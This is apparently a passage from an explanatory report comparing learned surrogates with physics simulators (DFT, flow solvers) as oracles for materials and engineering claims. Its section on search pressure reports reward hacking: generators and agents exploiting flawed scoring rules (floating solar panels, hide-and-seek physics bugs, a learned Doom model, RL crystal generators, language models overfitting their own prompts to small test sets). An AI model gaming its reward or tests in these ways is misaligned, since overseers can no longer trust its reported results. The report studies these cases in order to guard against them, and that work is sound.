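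If the claim was that the drag coefficient is below 1.1, a user would have rejected it based on the coarsest grid and accepted it based on either of the other two. Without the sequence of grids, the user could not tell which result to trust. The same test can expose a candidate that exploits the errors of a coarse grid. But refinement is slow. In three dimensions, each halving of the grid spacing multiplies the number of cells by eight, and a solver that also has to halve its time step does 16 times the work.

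A single mesh refinement doesn't by itself give the original mesh's error. When Sharpe and colleagues refined their mesh by a factor of 1.5, their result changed by 1.4%. The original mesh's error would then be about 2.5% if the solver converged at second order and 4.2% if it converged at first order. Both are well below the 8.2% error of their best network.

### Convergence and agreement between DFT codes

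A DFT calculation has several settings that work like the grid spacing:

- **Basis cutoff.** Many DFT codes build the electrons' wave functions by adding together simple waves. The cutoff sets the shortest wavelength they include, so raising it captures finer detail.
- **Sampling mesh.** The energy of a repeating crystal is an average over electron states with different wave vectors. The code calculates it at a finite mesh of them, called k-points.
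- **Self-consistency threshold.** The code repeats its electron calculation until the energy changes by less than a chosen amount.

For example, in *Testing the r2SCAN density functional for the thermodynamic stability of solids*, Kothakonda, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) used a cutoff of 600 eV and ran the electron calculation until the total energy converged to within 10⁻⁷ eV.

Changing a simulator's numerical settings can show which of its results to distrust. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) reports the equilibrium volumes of 960 crystals, calculated twice, the second time with a denser sampling mesh. The volume changed by less than 0.07% for all but two crystals, one of which, RbO₃, changed by 3.7%.

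Convergence tests can't reveal a bug, since the code may still converge smoothly to the wrong answer. Researchers therefore run independent codes on the same crystals. In *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016), 69 developers and expert users compared 15 codes, in 40 variants, on crystals of 71 elements. For each crystal, they calculated how the energy changes as the volume varies by up to 6% either way, then took the root-mean-square difference between the curves from two codes. Codes that treat every electron explicitly differed by at most 1 meV per atom on average. For copper, silver and gold, they differed by 0.8 meV per atom, while two sets of high-quality measurements, converted to the same scale, differed by 1.0 meV per atom.

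Most codes save time by replacing the inner electrons of each atom with a pseudopotential, a simplified stand-in that developers construct for each element. The best recent sets were about as precise as the all-electron codes, but a 1998 set for the code CASTEP was off by 6.5 meV per atom, against 0.7 for its 2015 successor. A simulator can thus contain tuned parts that are poor, and developers find this out by comparing codes.

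The 960 crystals of Bosoni and colleagues also test whether a simulator works on inputs nobody has seen. The set places every element from hydrogen to curium in the same ten simple structures, four of the pure element and six oxides. Most of these crystals don't exist in nature, and some, such as an oxide of helium, are chemically implausible. Two all-electron codes still agreed on the equilibrium volume to within 0.1% for 93% of them. This agreement shows that both codes solve the PBE equations correctly far from familiar chemistry, but it can't show that PBE itself is accurate there, because there are no measurements to compare it with.

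Precision in one quantity doesn't guarantee precision in another. Bosoni and colleagues warn against using their data for formation energies, which can be wrong by as much as 1 eV per atom. They had kept the settings consistent across volumes of the same crystal, but a formation energy compares different crystals. They also found that erbium in the diamond structure has two energy minima at very different volumes. Which one is lower depends on a technical setting for how electrons fill the available states, so a careless user could get either answer from a code that works correctly.

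### Why a trained network has no equivalent setting

Once training ends, a network's weights stay fixed, and more computing time doesn't bring its answer closer to the truth. Higher arithmetic precision removes only rounding error. Running a neural operator on a finer grid gives more output points, but the errors it learned remain. Tightening the force tolerance when relaxing a crystal with a learned potential only brings the crystal closer to a minimum of the learned energy surface, and the DFT minimum may be somewhere else.

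Training a larger network on more data usually lowers its average error, but no formula predicts how the error will change for the particular crystal in a claim, and it may grow. Even with unlimited PBE training data, the network could at best match PBE. Comparing several networks is less informative than comparing several codes, because networks trained on the same data can share its gaps. Substituting a network's predicted flow back into the equations can expose some errors, but it doesn't supply the correct flow.

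### What convergence leaves out

A converged DFT result can still be physically wrong. DFT is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of the exchange-correlation energy, the term that covers the hardest part of how electrons interact, so calculations use approximations called functionals. PBE calculates this energy from the electron density and how steeply the density varies. The newer r²SCAN also uses the electrons' local kinetic energy and takes more computation. Two codes that run PBE correctly will give the same result, including the error due to PBE.

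*Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared both functionals with measured formation energies for 1,234 compounds. Kothakonda and colleagues made a similar comparison for 1,015 solids, grouped by type. The table gives average absolute errors against experiment, in meV per atom.

| Solids | PBE | r²SCAN | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,234 compounds of many kinds | 164 | 87 | Huang and colleagues |
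| Transition metals combined with other elements | 137 | 97 | Kothakonda and colleagues |
| Weakly bound solids | 86 | 84 | Kothakonda and colleagues |
| Compounds of transition metals only | 70 | 86 | Kothakonda and colleagues |

The functional doesn't cause all of this error, since measurements have their own uncertainty and the reference values are for room temperature, while the calculations are for absolute zero. Formation energies also vary between functionals, by an average of 107 meV per atom when Huang and colleagues compared them on the same 380,190 structures. That is several times the error of the best learned potentials against DFT, though the test sets aren't the same.

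Unlike a grid, a functional can't be refined step by step toward a known limit. r²SCAN is more sophisticated than PBE and better on average, but worse for compounds made only of transition metals. It also overestimates the magnetization of iron by 24%, while PBE is within 2%. *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (2026) used AI agents to revise r²SCAN. It reports an average error in the band gaps of 24 solids of 1.66 eV for PBE, 1.26 eV for r²SCAN and 0.96 eV for the revised version. Nobody can extrapolate from this improvement to the true gap. Estimating modelling error, like estimating surrogate error, therefore requires comparison with an outside reference.

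### Why DFT errors partly cancel

DFT can be useful for checking stability claims even when its errors are near 100 meV per atom. A stability check compares a compound with its competitors, and DFT tends to make similar errors for similar compounds, so the errors partly cancel. If they were independent, DFT would be almost useless for these claims, because a difference of a few tens of meV often decides whether a compound is stable.

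PBE, for instance, binds atoms too weakly. *Performance of the strongly constrained and appropriately normed density functional* (2018) reports that it underestimates the formation energies of strongly bound compounds by roughly 10%. Suppose a compound's true formation energy is −2.00 eV per atom and that of the best competing mixture is −1.95. If PBE returns exactly 90% of each, it gives −1.80 and −1.755. Both are off by about 200 meV per atom, but the gap between them shrinks only from 50 to 45 meV, and a purely proportional error like this would never change which is more stable.

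Real errors are less regular, so they cancel only partly. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020) puts DFT's typical error for formation energies at 100 to 200 meV per atom. For many decomposition reactions, which a stability check examines, the error is as low as about 40 meV per atom.

They then tested whether machine-learned models get the same benefit. Five published models predicted formation energies from chemical formulas alone, and most came about as close to DFT as DFT comes to experiment. But their errors in decomposition energy were almost as large as their errors in formation energy, so very little of the error cancelled. Between 25% and 38% of the compounds they predicted to be stable were unstable according to DFT. The models had learned which groups of materials have similar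 formation energies, but generally couldn't distinguish stable compounds from unstable ones within a group.

This result provides little evidence about current learned potentials, which use the positions of the atoms and do far better on Matbench Discovery. But it shows why two oracles with the same average error can give very different verdicts if only one of them makes the same mistake on a compound and its competitors.

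Error cancellation in DFT also fails in some cases. For about 3% of the materials that Bartel and colleagues examined, the only competitors are the pure elements, so the full formation-energy error remains. In other cases, the competing compounds bond too differently for their errors to cancel. Huang and colleagues found that PBE puts Fe₂O₃ (hematite, one of the world's main iron ores) 16.7 meV per atom above the hull and MnO 38.7 meV per atom above it, so a strict check with uncorrected PBE would reject both. r²SCAN puts both on the hull. Researchers often reduce such errors by adding corrections fitted to experiments, but the method is then no longer purely first-principles.

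Huang and colleagues also trained a network to convert PBE energies to r²SCAN ones, with an average error of 14.3 meV per atom. The network agreed with r²SCAN on six of the eight phases on which the two functionals disagreed. But it placed MoCl₄ on the hull, while r²SCAN places it 116 meV per atom above. They recommend confirming decisive cases near the hull with an explicit calculation, as defenders of simulators want.

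### Crystals that would not be ordered

A standard DFT stability check assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, even with a better functional. Many real crystals have substitutional disorder, in which two elements randomly share the same kind of site, as sodium and antimony do in NaSbS₂.

Disorder can make a crystal more stable as the temperature rises, because a random arrangement has more entropy and so a lower free energy. If two elements mix evenly and completely at random, the free energy falls by kT ln 2 per mixed site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin, that is about 60 meV per mixed site, or about 30 meV per atom if half of the crystal's atoms sit on mixed sites, as in NaSbS₂. The ordered crystal that DFT calculates to be most stable may therefore not be the one that forms in the furnace.

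This problem could affect much of GNoME, the best-known collection of predicted crystals. Google DeepMind built it by using neural networks to find promising candidates and DFT to evaluate them. Its public dataset contains 554,054 structures within 1 meV per atom of the hull. *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 80 to 84% of these structures would have substitutional disorder in practice. The estimate was 39 to 47% for compounds in the Materials Project with no matching entry in the main database of experimental structures.

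The estimates come from a neural network whose only input is a compound's chemical formula. It was trained and tested on about 119,000 experimental structures, 35% of them disordered, and classified 90% of the test set correctly. The lower figure in each range uses a stricter threshold, at which the network wrongly flags just under 5% of ordered test crystals as disordered.

So the evidence against the simulator's results comes from a learned surrogate applied to unfamiliar inputs. GNoME's compounds tend to contain more elements than the training examples, and Jakob and colleagues warn that this makes their estimate considerably uncertain. Two small checks support the estimate. Other researchers had examined ten random GNoME structures and suspected artificial ordering in all of them, and the network flagged nine. An autonomous laboratory had made 35 compounds predicted by the Materials Project,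 23 of which turned out to have known disordered forms. The network flagged 16 of those 23.

Other methods give very different numbers. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) looked for known disordered crystals from which predicted ones could derive, and found a match for only 0.73% of a large GNoME sample. It treats this as a lower bound because the experimental record covers few of the relevant families. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) examined 45,195 four-element GNoME compounds that contain at least three metals and that its model predicted could be made. In 86% of them, at least two of the metals have atoms of similar size and so might mix, though similar size alone isn't enough to cause disorder. Disorder probably affects a large share of GNoME, but the 80% figure is a prediction that nobody has tested at scale.

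If a compound is disordered, the claim that the predicted ordered crystal is stable is false. Chemists may still be able to make something with the predicted formula, though, and Jakob and colleagues note that the ordered version can give a rough idea of its properties.

The DFT check also assumes perfect order, so a surrogate that reproduced DFT exactly would accept the same false claims, though the University of Bayreuth's press release for the study, *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025), presents this as a problem with AI. Simulators can handle disorder by calculating many random arrangements in large cells, but this takes far too much computation for a large screen. Learned models may help. Jakob and colleagues suggest using learned potentials for the sampling, and *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) proposes classifiers that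 pick out the ordered candidates that need sampling.

A simulator is therefore a strong reference for what a set of equations implies but a weaker one for what a laboratory will measure. Convergence tests and a second code can settle claims about the equations. Claims about measurements also need evidence that the functional works for similar compounds and that the calculation describes the material someone would actually make. For example, a more careful PBE calculation should confirm the true claim that Fe₂O₃ lies above the uncorrected PBE hull, but refining the calculation within PBE would not reveal that the claim "Fe₂O₃ is unstable" is false.

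## The case that search pressure defeats either kind

Arguments for surrogates and for simulators mostly concern claims already made. In a search, the oracle also shapes the claims, because a person or program generates many candidates, scores them and puts forward only the best. A third view holds that in a search, the choice between a learned oracle and one that solves equations matters less. Either kind has flaws, and a long enough search will find candidates that score well because of them. On this view, the scoring rule deserves as much scrutiny as the oracle. The rule includes everything that turns the oracle's output into a score, such as the choice of quantity, the list of competing phases and any limits on which candidates are valid.

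When many candidates are ranked by noisy scores, the top score usually overstates that candidate's true quality. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, is a more severe form of the same problem, in which training produces a system that exploits flaws in its reward.

### How much the best score overstates

Suppose a search uses an oracle to score many equally good candidates, and the oracle's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. The top candidate is then the one with the largest error in its favour. That error averages about 3.2s among 1,000 candidates and about 4.9s among a million.

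The leading potential on Matbench Discovery has a mean absolute error of 0.017 eV per atom against DFT. If its errors were normal, their standard deviation s would be about 0.021 eV per atom. Among 1,000 equally stable crystals, the one predicted to be most stable would then look about 0.07 eV per atom more stable than it is. Among a million, the error would be about 0.10 eV per atom. Crystals within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull are commonly called metastable, meaning they are close enough to it that they might exist. If a million crystals all lay at that threshold, the one predicted to be most stable would appear to lie on the hull.

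The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.5s for 100 to 4.9s for a million. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit of s√(2 ln K) for K candidates, which is 3.7s for 1,000 and 5.3s for a million. This limit holds even if the candidates aren't equally good or their errors aren't independent, as long as large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

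Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the problem. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation t, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by

κ · s² / √(s² + t²)

where κ is the 3.2 or 4.9 from above. The table applies the formula to crystals with s = 21 meV per atom. All its figures are in meV per atom.

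| True spread t | Overstatement, best of 1,000 | Overstatement, best of a million | True advantage of the best of 1,000 over the average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 102 | 0 |
| 21 | 48 | 72 | 48 |
| 100 | 14 | 21 | 317 |

When candidates vary widely in quality, the winner scores highest mostly because it is good and only slightly because the oracle's error favors it. Selection does the most harm late in a search, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal and the oracle's error determines which one ranks first. The last row is probably too optimistic for crystals, because few undiscovered compounds are likely to lie far below a hull that already contains many known phases.

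Accepting or rejecting a single claim has a similar effect. If a crystal truly lies one standard deviation above the threshold, the oracle accepts it only when the error favours it by at least that much. Hu and Tang calculate that the error averages 1.53 standard deviations in those cases.

They also measured the effect with an oracle that contains no surrogate. Language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

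The assumption of normal errors matters most. Suppose a potential makes one crystal in 1,000 look at least 1 eV per atom too stable. A search of 1,000 random crystals then has a 63% chance of including such a crystal, which would probably rank first. Large errors of some kind do occur, as the figures for eSEN-30M-OAM showed. Errors that similar crystals share also matter, because if a potential underestimates the energies of all compounds of two particular elements, a search will concentrate on those elements.

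For this reason, good average accuracy offers little protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, yet none of the benefit it predicts for the best-looking choice is real. The optimization picks a choice for which the model had little data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that a learned model of an agent's environment can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one step that the agent learns to repeat. They propose measuring such a model by the largest gap between predicted and real performance over all the strategies an agent might use.

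How much error a search can exploit also depends on whether its results are judged against DFT or experiment. Precise DFT codes agree to about 1 meV per atom, so a search using one of them has almost no numerical error to exploit, but it has much more error relative to experiment. Bartel and colleagues put DFT's typical error for many decomposition reactions at about 40 meV per atom. If that is the standard deviation, the crystal that DFT ranks most stable among 1,000 equally stable ones would look 130 meV per atom too stable. A surrogate that adds an independent error of 21 meV per atom would raise this to 146. Under these assumptions, most of the overstatement would remain if the search used DFT directly. Rare but large surrogate errors would weaken that conclusion.

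### Solar panels that float

Exploits of a physics code can be easy to see. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) looks for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat panel on the same roof. Upright and tilted panels can catch the low sun in the morning and evening, but they also shade one another.

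A language model wrote programs that each generate a structure out of triangular panels. An optics simulator scored each structure by the energy it would collect in Boston on 21 June, and in a tree search, the language model modified programs to raise the score. The simulator has no trained component. For every six minutes of daylight, it calculates the sun's position, divides each panel into small cells, and traces a ray from the centre of each cell toward the sun to check whether another panel blocks it. It then uses standard reflection equations to calculate how much light the cell absorbs, and follows the reflected light for one more bounce.

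The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. Light passed beneath these panels and reached others below. A coding agent identified the problem and wrote a check that starts from the panels touching the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. If the check can't reach every panel, the structure receives a large penalty.

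The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps between panels were so small that the ray tracer failed to register some of the panels as solid. Light passed through them, and the simulator counted it more than once. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlapping panels and enforced the limits of the box that had to contain the structure, since some designs had avoided shadows by placing panels outside it.

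The floating panels and the slivers have different causes. The simulator may have computed the optics of the floating panels correctly, because light would pass under a panel that hung in the air. The scoring rule didn't require anything to support the panels, so a more precise optics calculation would have given the same high score. With the slivers, the simulator failed to solve its own equations, under which a solid panel blocks light. A more precise ray tracer should lower that score.

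After the patches, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel and 2.9% more than an open cube with the same panel area, a design proposed in 2012. These figures come from the patched simulator, so they could still reflect an exploit that nobody has noticed. The coding agent and a human expert looked for exploits by examining the winning designs, which works best when an exploit produces a design that looks absurd.

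### Physics engines, a learned game and a real circuit

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects older cases, including a 2020 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. The MuJoCo physics engine calculated how the agents, boxes and ramps moved. In the first version, the playing area had no edge, so hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers added boundaries, seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over the hiders' walls, because agents could push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use it.

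The missing boundary and the pushing rule were faults in how the researchers set up the game. The problem with the ramp probably came from a numerical flaw in how the engine handles contact between solid objects.

Their collection also includes an example with a learned model. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, and it could make fireballs disappear as they formed. The real game allows neither, so the agent had found situations in which the network's predictions were wrong.

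Search pressure can also defeat physical measurements. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real circuit to produce a steady electrical oscillation. The winning circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The signal was real, so there was no surrogate or simulator error. The circuit scored well because the scoring rule sampled the output for only two milliseconds and didn't require the circuit to generate the oscillation itself.

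### A crystal generator trained against a learned potential

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of search against a learned potential in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*. They used reinforcement learning to steer OMatG, a generative model trained on known crystals, toward new crystals close to the hull. In each of 750 rounds, the model generated 64 structures in groups of 16. The learned potential UMA relaxed each structure, and the reward combined its energy above the hull with novelty and variety. Training then favoured the structures that scored above their group's average, including their choice of elements.

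A public benchmark, LeMat-GenBench, evaluated 2,500 structures from the model before and after training. To succeed, a structure had to be unique, absent from about 5.3 million reference structures, and within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull according to at least two of three potentials. The success rate rose from 13.4% to 45.5%.

Simply generating more structures didn't help. The team scored about 48,000 structures from the original model, roughly as many as the training used, and kept the best 2,500, but the success rate was only 7.7%. Most of those were known crystals. Training the atom positions but not the choice of elements gave 9.8%, though that control also used a simpler reward.

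The final reward came after a series of exploits:

| What the reward measured | What training produced | How the team responded |
|---|---|---|
| How little the atoms move during relaxation | Structures that barely moved but had implausible energies | Rewarded low energy instead |
| Formation energy | Strongly bound fluorides far above the hull | Rewarded closeness to the hull |
| Energy above the hull, with extra credit below zero | Lithium–oxygen compounds apparently far below the hull | Gave no extra credit below zero |
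| The same with that limit, plus a term for geometry | Oxygen and fluorine compounds with few known competitors | Withheld the score where the hull has too few known phases |
| The nearly final reward | Single elements packed in new ways | Penalized all single-element structures |

With the formation-energy reward, the share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%. Their median formation energy was −2.31 eV per atom, which looks very stable, but their median distance above the hull was 1.08 eV per atom because other compounds of the same elements had even lower energies. The reward would fail even if UMA calculated every energy correctly.

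In their main account, Prakash and colleagues attribute the lithium–oxygen compounds to both an error in the potential and the small number of competing phases in the hull, but their appendix mentions only the hull. Either problem would make a compound look too stable. Ending the extra credit below zero removed the incentive but did not show how much each problem contributed.

When a hull contains few known phases, a distance near zero is weak evidence that a structure is stable, even if every energy is exact. The team first penalized departures from the original model's choice of elements, but the share of structures containing fluorine still rose from 12% to 60%. They then withheld the reward from structures whose elements had fewer than 12 reference phases near the hull.

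Withholding the reward created another loophole, because structures on sparse hulls now received neither reward nor penalty, while poor structures elsewhere received a penalty. Training therefore shifted the model toward sparse hulls, especially those of single elements. Magnesium, for example, normally forms a hexagonal crystal, but the model could propose a cubic packing that lies close to the hull and matches nothing in the reference data. Such structures made up 53.5% of that run's successes on the benchmark. When the team ran 20 of them through the evaluation code for MatterGen, another generator, the code classified 16 as stable, unique and new.

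More intense selection made the problem worse. For the same total number of structures, an earlier version of this run produced 307 single-element successes per 1,000 structures with groups of 32, compared with 253 with groups of 16. A penalty for single-element structures reduced them to 0.4% of successes in the final model.

### What DFT could and couldn't confirm

DFT played no part in the rewards, so the team used it to check 67 structures whose hulls had enough reference phases. DFT and UMA agreed in 63 cases on whether the crystal was within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. These structures came from several runs, and for those from the final model, the two methods agreed in 20 of 22 cases. Their energies above the hull differed by an average of 16 meV per atom, ignoring sign, and DFT's were higher by an average of 10 meV. Selection could have caused this gap by favouring crystals whose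 energies UMA underestimated, but UMA might also underestimate these energies in general.

In all four disagreements, UMA falsely accepted a compound that DFT rejected. UMA put a compound of rubidium, oxygen and fluorine 79 meV per atom above the hull, while DFT put it 190 above. Mg₂Yb₄ was 12 meV below the hull according to UMA and 155 above according to DFT, although the databases used to build the hull treat ytterbium inconsistently, which may account for part of the gap. The largest difference was for Co₁₀Ho, which counted as an agreement because both methods rejected it, UMA narrowly at 101 meV and DFT clearly at 283.

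The team checked another 21 structures on sparse hulls. DFT's energies were again close to UMA's, and the two methods classified 19 of the structures the same way. But this agreement couldn't establish whether the crystals were stable, because the DFT hull lacked the same competing phases. A more accurate oracle would have the same problem until someone calculated the energies of the missing phases.

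The improvement doesn't depend on sparse hulls, which account for 23.5% of the final model's successes and 21.7% of the original's. Without them, the success rate still rises from about 10% to 35%. However, 7 out of 2,500 structures were new, unique and fully on the hull after training, compared with 8 before. The reward gave a crystal 70 meV above the hull nearly as much credit as one on it, and training produced many more crystals near the hull but no more on it.

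The same paper offers some evidence that the scoring rule matters more generally. When the team replaced their reward with one from another project, Chemeleon2, the same generator reached only 18.6%. The two rewards use different potentials and scoring rules, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. But the Chemeleon2 reward gave much of its weight to novelty and variety, which did little to move structures closer to the hull.

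### Sorting the exploits by cause

| Cause | Examples | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned error | Disappearing fireballs; possibly part of the lithium–oxygen problem | The simulator or game that the model imitates |
| Numerical flaw | Panel slivers; probably the ramp pushed through a wall | Finer settings or an independent code |
| Faulty specification | Floating panels; strongly bound fluorides; sparse hulls; repacked elements; the radio circuit | A check on whether the score measures what people wanted |

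Most of these exploits come from faulty specifications, so replacing a surrogate with a simulator would not remove them. For instance, DFT would also give the cubic magnesium an energy close to the hull. This is the best evidence for the third view.

The cases don't show how common each cause is, though. People notice a floating solar panel or a list of new materials full of pure metals, but an alloy whose energy is wrong by 0.1 eV per atom looks like any other. Errors in learned models are therefore probably underrepresented. Searches can also exploit predictors of molecular properties, whose wrong values may look just as ordinary.

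The oracles were still useful under search pressure once the researchers had repaired the scoring rules. Both searches then returned reasonable candidates, and DFT supported most of the crystal claims that it could test. To make the repairs, people had to inspect the winning candidates and work out what had gone wrong. Each repair in the crystal study addressed an exploit that had already appeared, so a new search with a different generator could find another.

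### A comparison at equal search effort

The two main studies can't show which kind of oracle is easier to exploit, because the solar-panel search used only a simulator and the crystal search used only learned potentials for scoring. Li and colleagues found nearly equal gains with three reward oracles for transition states, but didn't train a version with DFT as the reward.

The closest comparison comes from *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which optimizers and AI agents searched for aircraft wings with a high ratio of lift to drag. A learned surrogate, AeroTransformer, scores a wing in about a second, while the flow solver needs about 30 processor-core hours on average. Each search could run the solver 32 times, and most methods could also call the surrogate 4,096 times.

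In one search, an agent optimized wing designs against the surrogate, and the predictions became less reliable as they rose. The surrogate predicted a ratio of 32.76 for the first wing, and the solver gave 32.06. For the next wing, the surrogate predicted 35.70, but the solver gave only 33.15. The agent then penalized designs far from the surrogate's training data, and the next wing reached 33.40. This is a single example, and in another search the surrogate stayed within 0.5% of the solver.

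The solver returned no score for 4,009 of 6,629 requests, usually because the software couldn't build a valid mesh around the wing or the calculation ran out of time. The surrogate often gave high scores in the regions where the solver failed. But a failed calculation doesn't prove that a wing is bad. When Yang and colleagues used more mesh layers to retry 1,913 wings that had failed at the meshing stage, 605 produced a valid mesh.

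At a typical load, a method that used only the solver found a valid wing in 7 of 10 searches, with an average ratio of 17.0. The best method that combined the solver with a surrogate, and used solver results to guide new proposals, succeeded in all 10 and averaged 33.0. The budgets weren't equal, because the combined method started with 62 earlier solver results, nearly twice as many as a search could request. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) cites a study of electric motors in which combining a surrogate with finite-element calculations did better than finite-element calculations alone on the same budget.

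These results show that a surrogate can help a search that is limited to a few simulations. They don't show whether a simulator is harder to exploit than a surrogate, since a search has little chance of finding the solver's flaws in 32 calls. The wing study also uses the solver for its final evaluation, so a design that exploited the solver's flaws would count as a success.

A fair test would run the same generator from the same starting point, with the same scoring rule and hull, once with the surrogate as the oracle and once with the simulator. One version would have both searches score the same number of candidates, to show which oracle's flaws are easier to find. A second would give both the same total computing time, including the time to train the surrogate, to show which oracle produces more true discoveries. An oracle that neither search had used would then judge the winners and a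 random sample of other candidates, to separate the effect of selection from ordinary error. For crystals, that oracle could be a more accurate functional with the missing competing phases filled in, followed by laboratory synthesis of a few winners.

The important measurement would be how the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. If the third view is right, it should grow at a similar rate for both oracles. Much faster growth for the surrogate would support the people who prefer simulators. Even then, the surrogate could find more true candidates in the same computing time, despite a larger share of false ones. The crystal training scored about 48,000 structures, and the DFT relaxations in MPtrj already cover 146,000 materials, so a large research group could run the DFT half of this test.

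## Learned potentials on unfamiliar structures, compared with DFT

A search can push candidates away from an oracle's training data, but ordinary claims can also fall outside it. For example, claims that ions move easily through a battery material, or that a missing atom traps charge in a solar cell, concern atoms in positions they would never occupy in a relaxed crystal. People who prefer surrogates and people who prefer simulators disagree about how far learned potentials depart from DFT on such structures, and whether DFT has comparable failures.

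### Why unfamiliar structures are hard

Much of the training data comes from DFT relaxations, which mostly start close to an energy minimum and move toward it. Near a minimum, the energy follows roughly

E(x) ≈ E₀ + ½kx²

where x is how far the atoms have moved from the minimum and k is the curvature. Structures with small x tell the network about E₀ and k, but not about the energy further out. A DFT code solves the same equations at any x. A network has to extrapolate to compressed, stretched or defective structures, and nothing guarantees that its learned function continues in a physical way.

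Learned potentials also have trouble with charged defects. A vacancy, which is a site with a missing atom, can hold different numbers of electrons, and DFT gives a different energy surface for each number. Most learned potentials don't take charge as an input, so they return only one energy for each arrangement of atoms and can't match all the surfaces, however much data they are trained on.

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and mitigating distribution shifts for universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, found that even large models with extensive training data perform poorly on unfamiliar chemical systems. They suspect that this is partly due to current training methods, which leave the networks overfitted and with poor representations of unfamiliar systems. They tested two remedies that are applied when the model is given a new structure and need no new DFT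 results. Many potentials treat a structure as a graph with links between neighbouring atoms, and the first remedy changes these links so that the graph looks more like those in the training data. The second briefly trains the network on an easier task for the new structure, such as matching a simple physical model. Both reduced errors significantly, so some of the error on unfamiliar systems doesn't come from a lack of DFT data.

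### Softening, and what newer models do

The best-known error of this kind is softening, where a potential underpredicts energies and forces. *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* found it in three early potentials trained across the periodic table, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. All three had this error for surfaces, defects, moving ions, vibrations and high-energy structures in general, mainly because the learned energy surface curved too little. The paper attributes the low curvature to training data concentrated near equilibrium.

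Suppose softening causes a potential to underestimate the barrier for an ion to hop to the next site by 20%, giving 0.32 eV instead of 0.40 eV. The hopping rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so at room temperature the predicted rate would be about 22 times too high. A claim that the material conducts ions well could then pass when it should fail.

Because the error is so regular, a little extra training on the system of interest, called fine-tuning, can remove much of it. In *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy* (2025), the general-purpose potentials substantially underestimated the barrier for a vacancy to jump in molybdenum disulfide. After fine-tuning, they reproduced the DFT energies along the vacancy's path.

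The extra data must include the structures needed to correct the potential. In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, Wong and Yang (2026) adapted a MACE potential to a liquid solvent containing cobalt and lithium ions. In one procedure, the original potential generated all the structures for DFT to label. In the other, they retrained the potential after each nanosecond of simulation and used the new version to generate the next structures. With 50 structures each, the first procedure reduced the energy error from 21 to 10 meV per atom, and the second reduced it to 6. Force errors were nearly identical, but models from the first procedure produced chemical reactions that don't happen, because the original potential's bias had kept its simulations from reaching the structures that would have corrected it.

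*Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer potentials, without fine-tuning, against 17 simulations in which DFT supplied the forces at every step. The materials included metals, alloys, perovskites and molecular crystals at 293 to 1,500 kelvin, so the atoms were constantly moving away from their equilibrium positions. The table groups the potentials by training data. The pressure figures exclude molecular crystals.

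| Training data | Median force error (eV/Å) | Median pressure error (GPa) |
|---|---|---|
| MPtrj | 0.166 | 0.82 |
| MPtrj and Alexandria, another DFT database | 0.106 | 1.04 |
| Larger and more varied collections | 0.063 | 0.82 |
| Several kinds of dataset, including molecules | 0.054 | 3.40 |

Force errors fell by two thirds from the oldest group to the newest. The potentials also reproduced the typical distances between atoms well. The median error in every group was below 10%, on a scale where 0% is a perfect match with DFT and 100% is an ideal gas.

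Pressure predictions didn't improve, which may be partly due to the DFT calculations behind MPtrj. These used loose convergence settings, which may be good enough for energies and forces but not for the stresses that determine pressure.

For the alloy Pt₃Co, the larger of two UMA models gave a worse structure than the much older MACE-MP-0, and its pressure error was large enough to raise the average error for alloys in the newest group to 28 GPa. The test had fixed the crystal's dimensions at their experimental values, which were far from equilibrium for UMA. When Gawkowski and colleagues let the smaller UMA model relax the dimensions first, its pressures became reasonable.

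### False minima and missing repulsion

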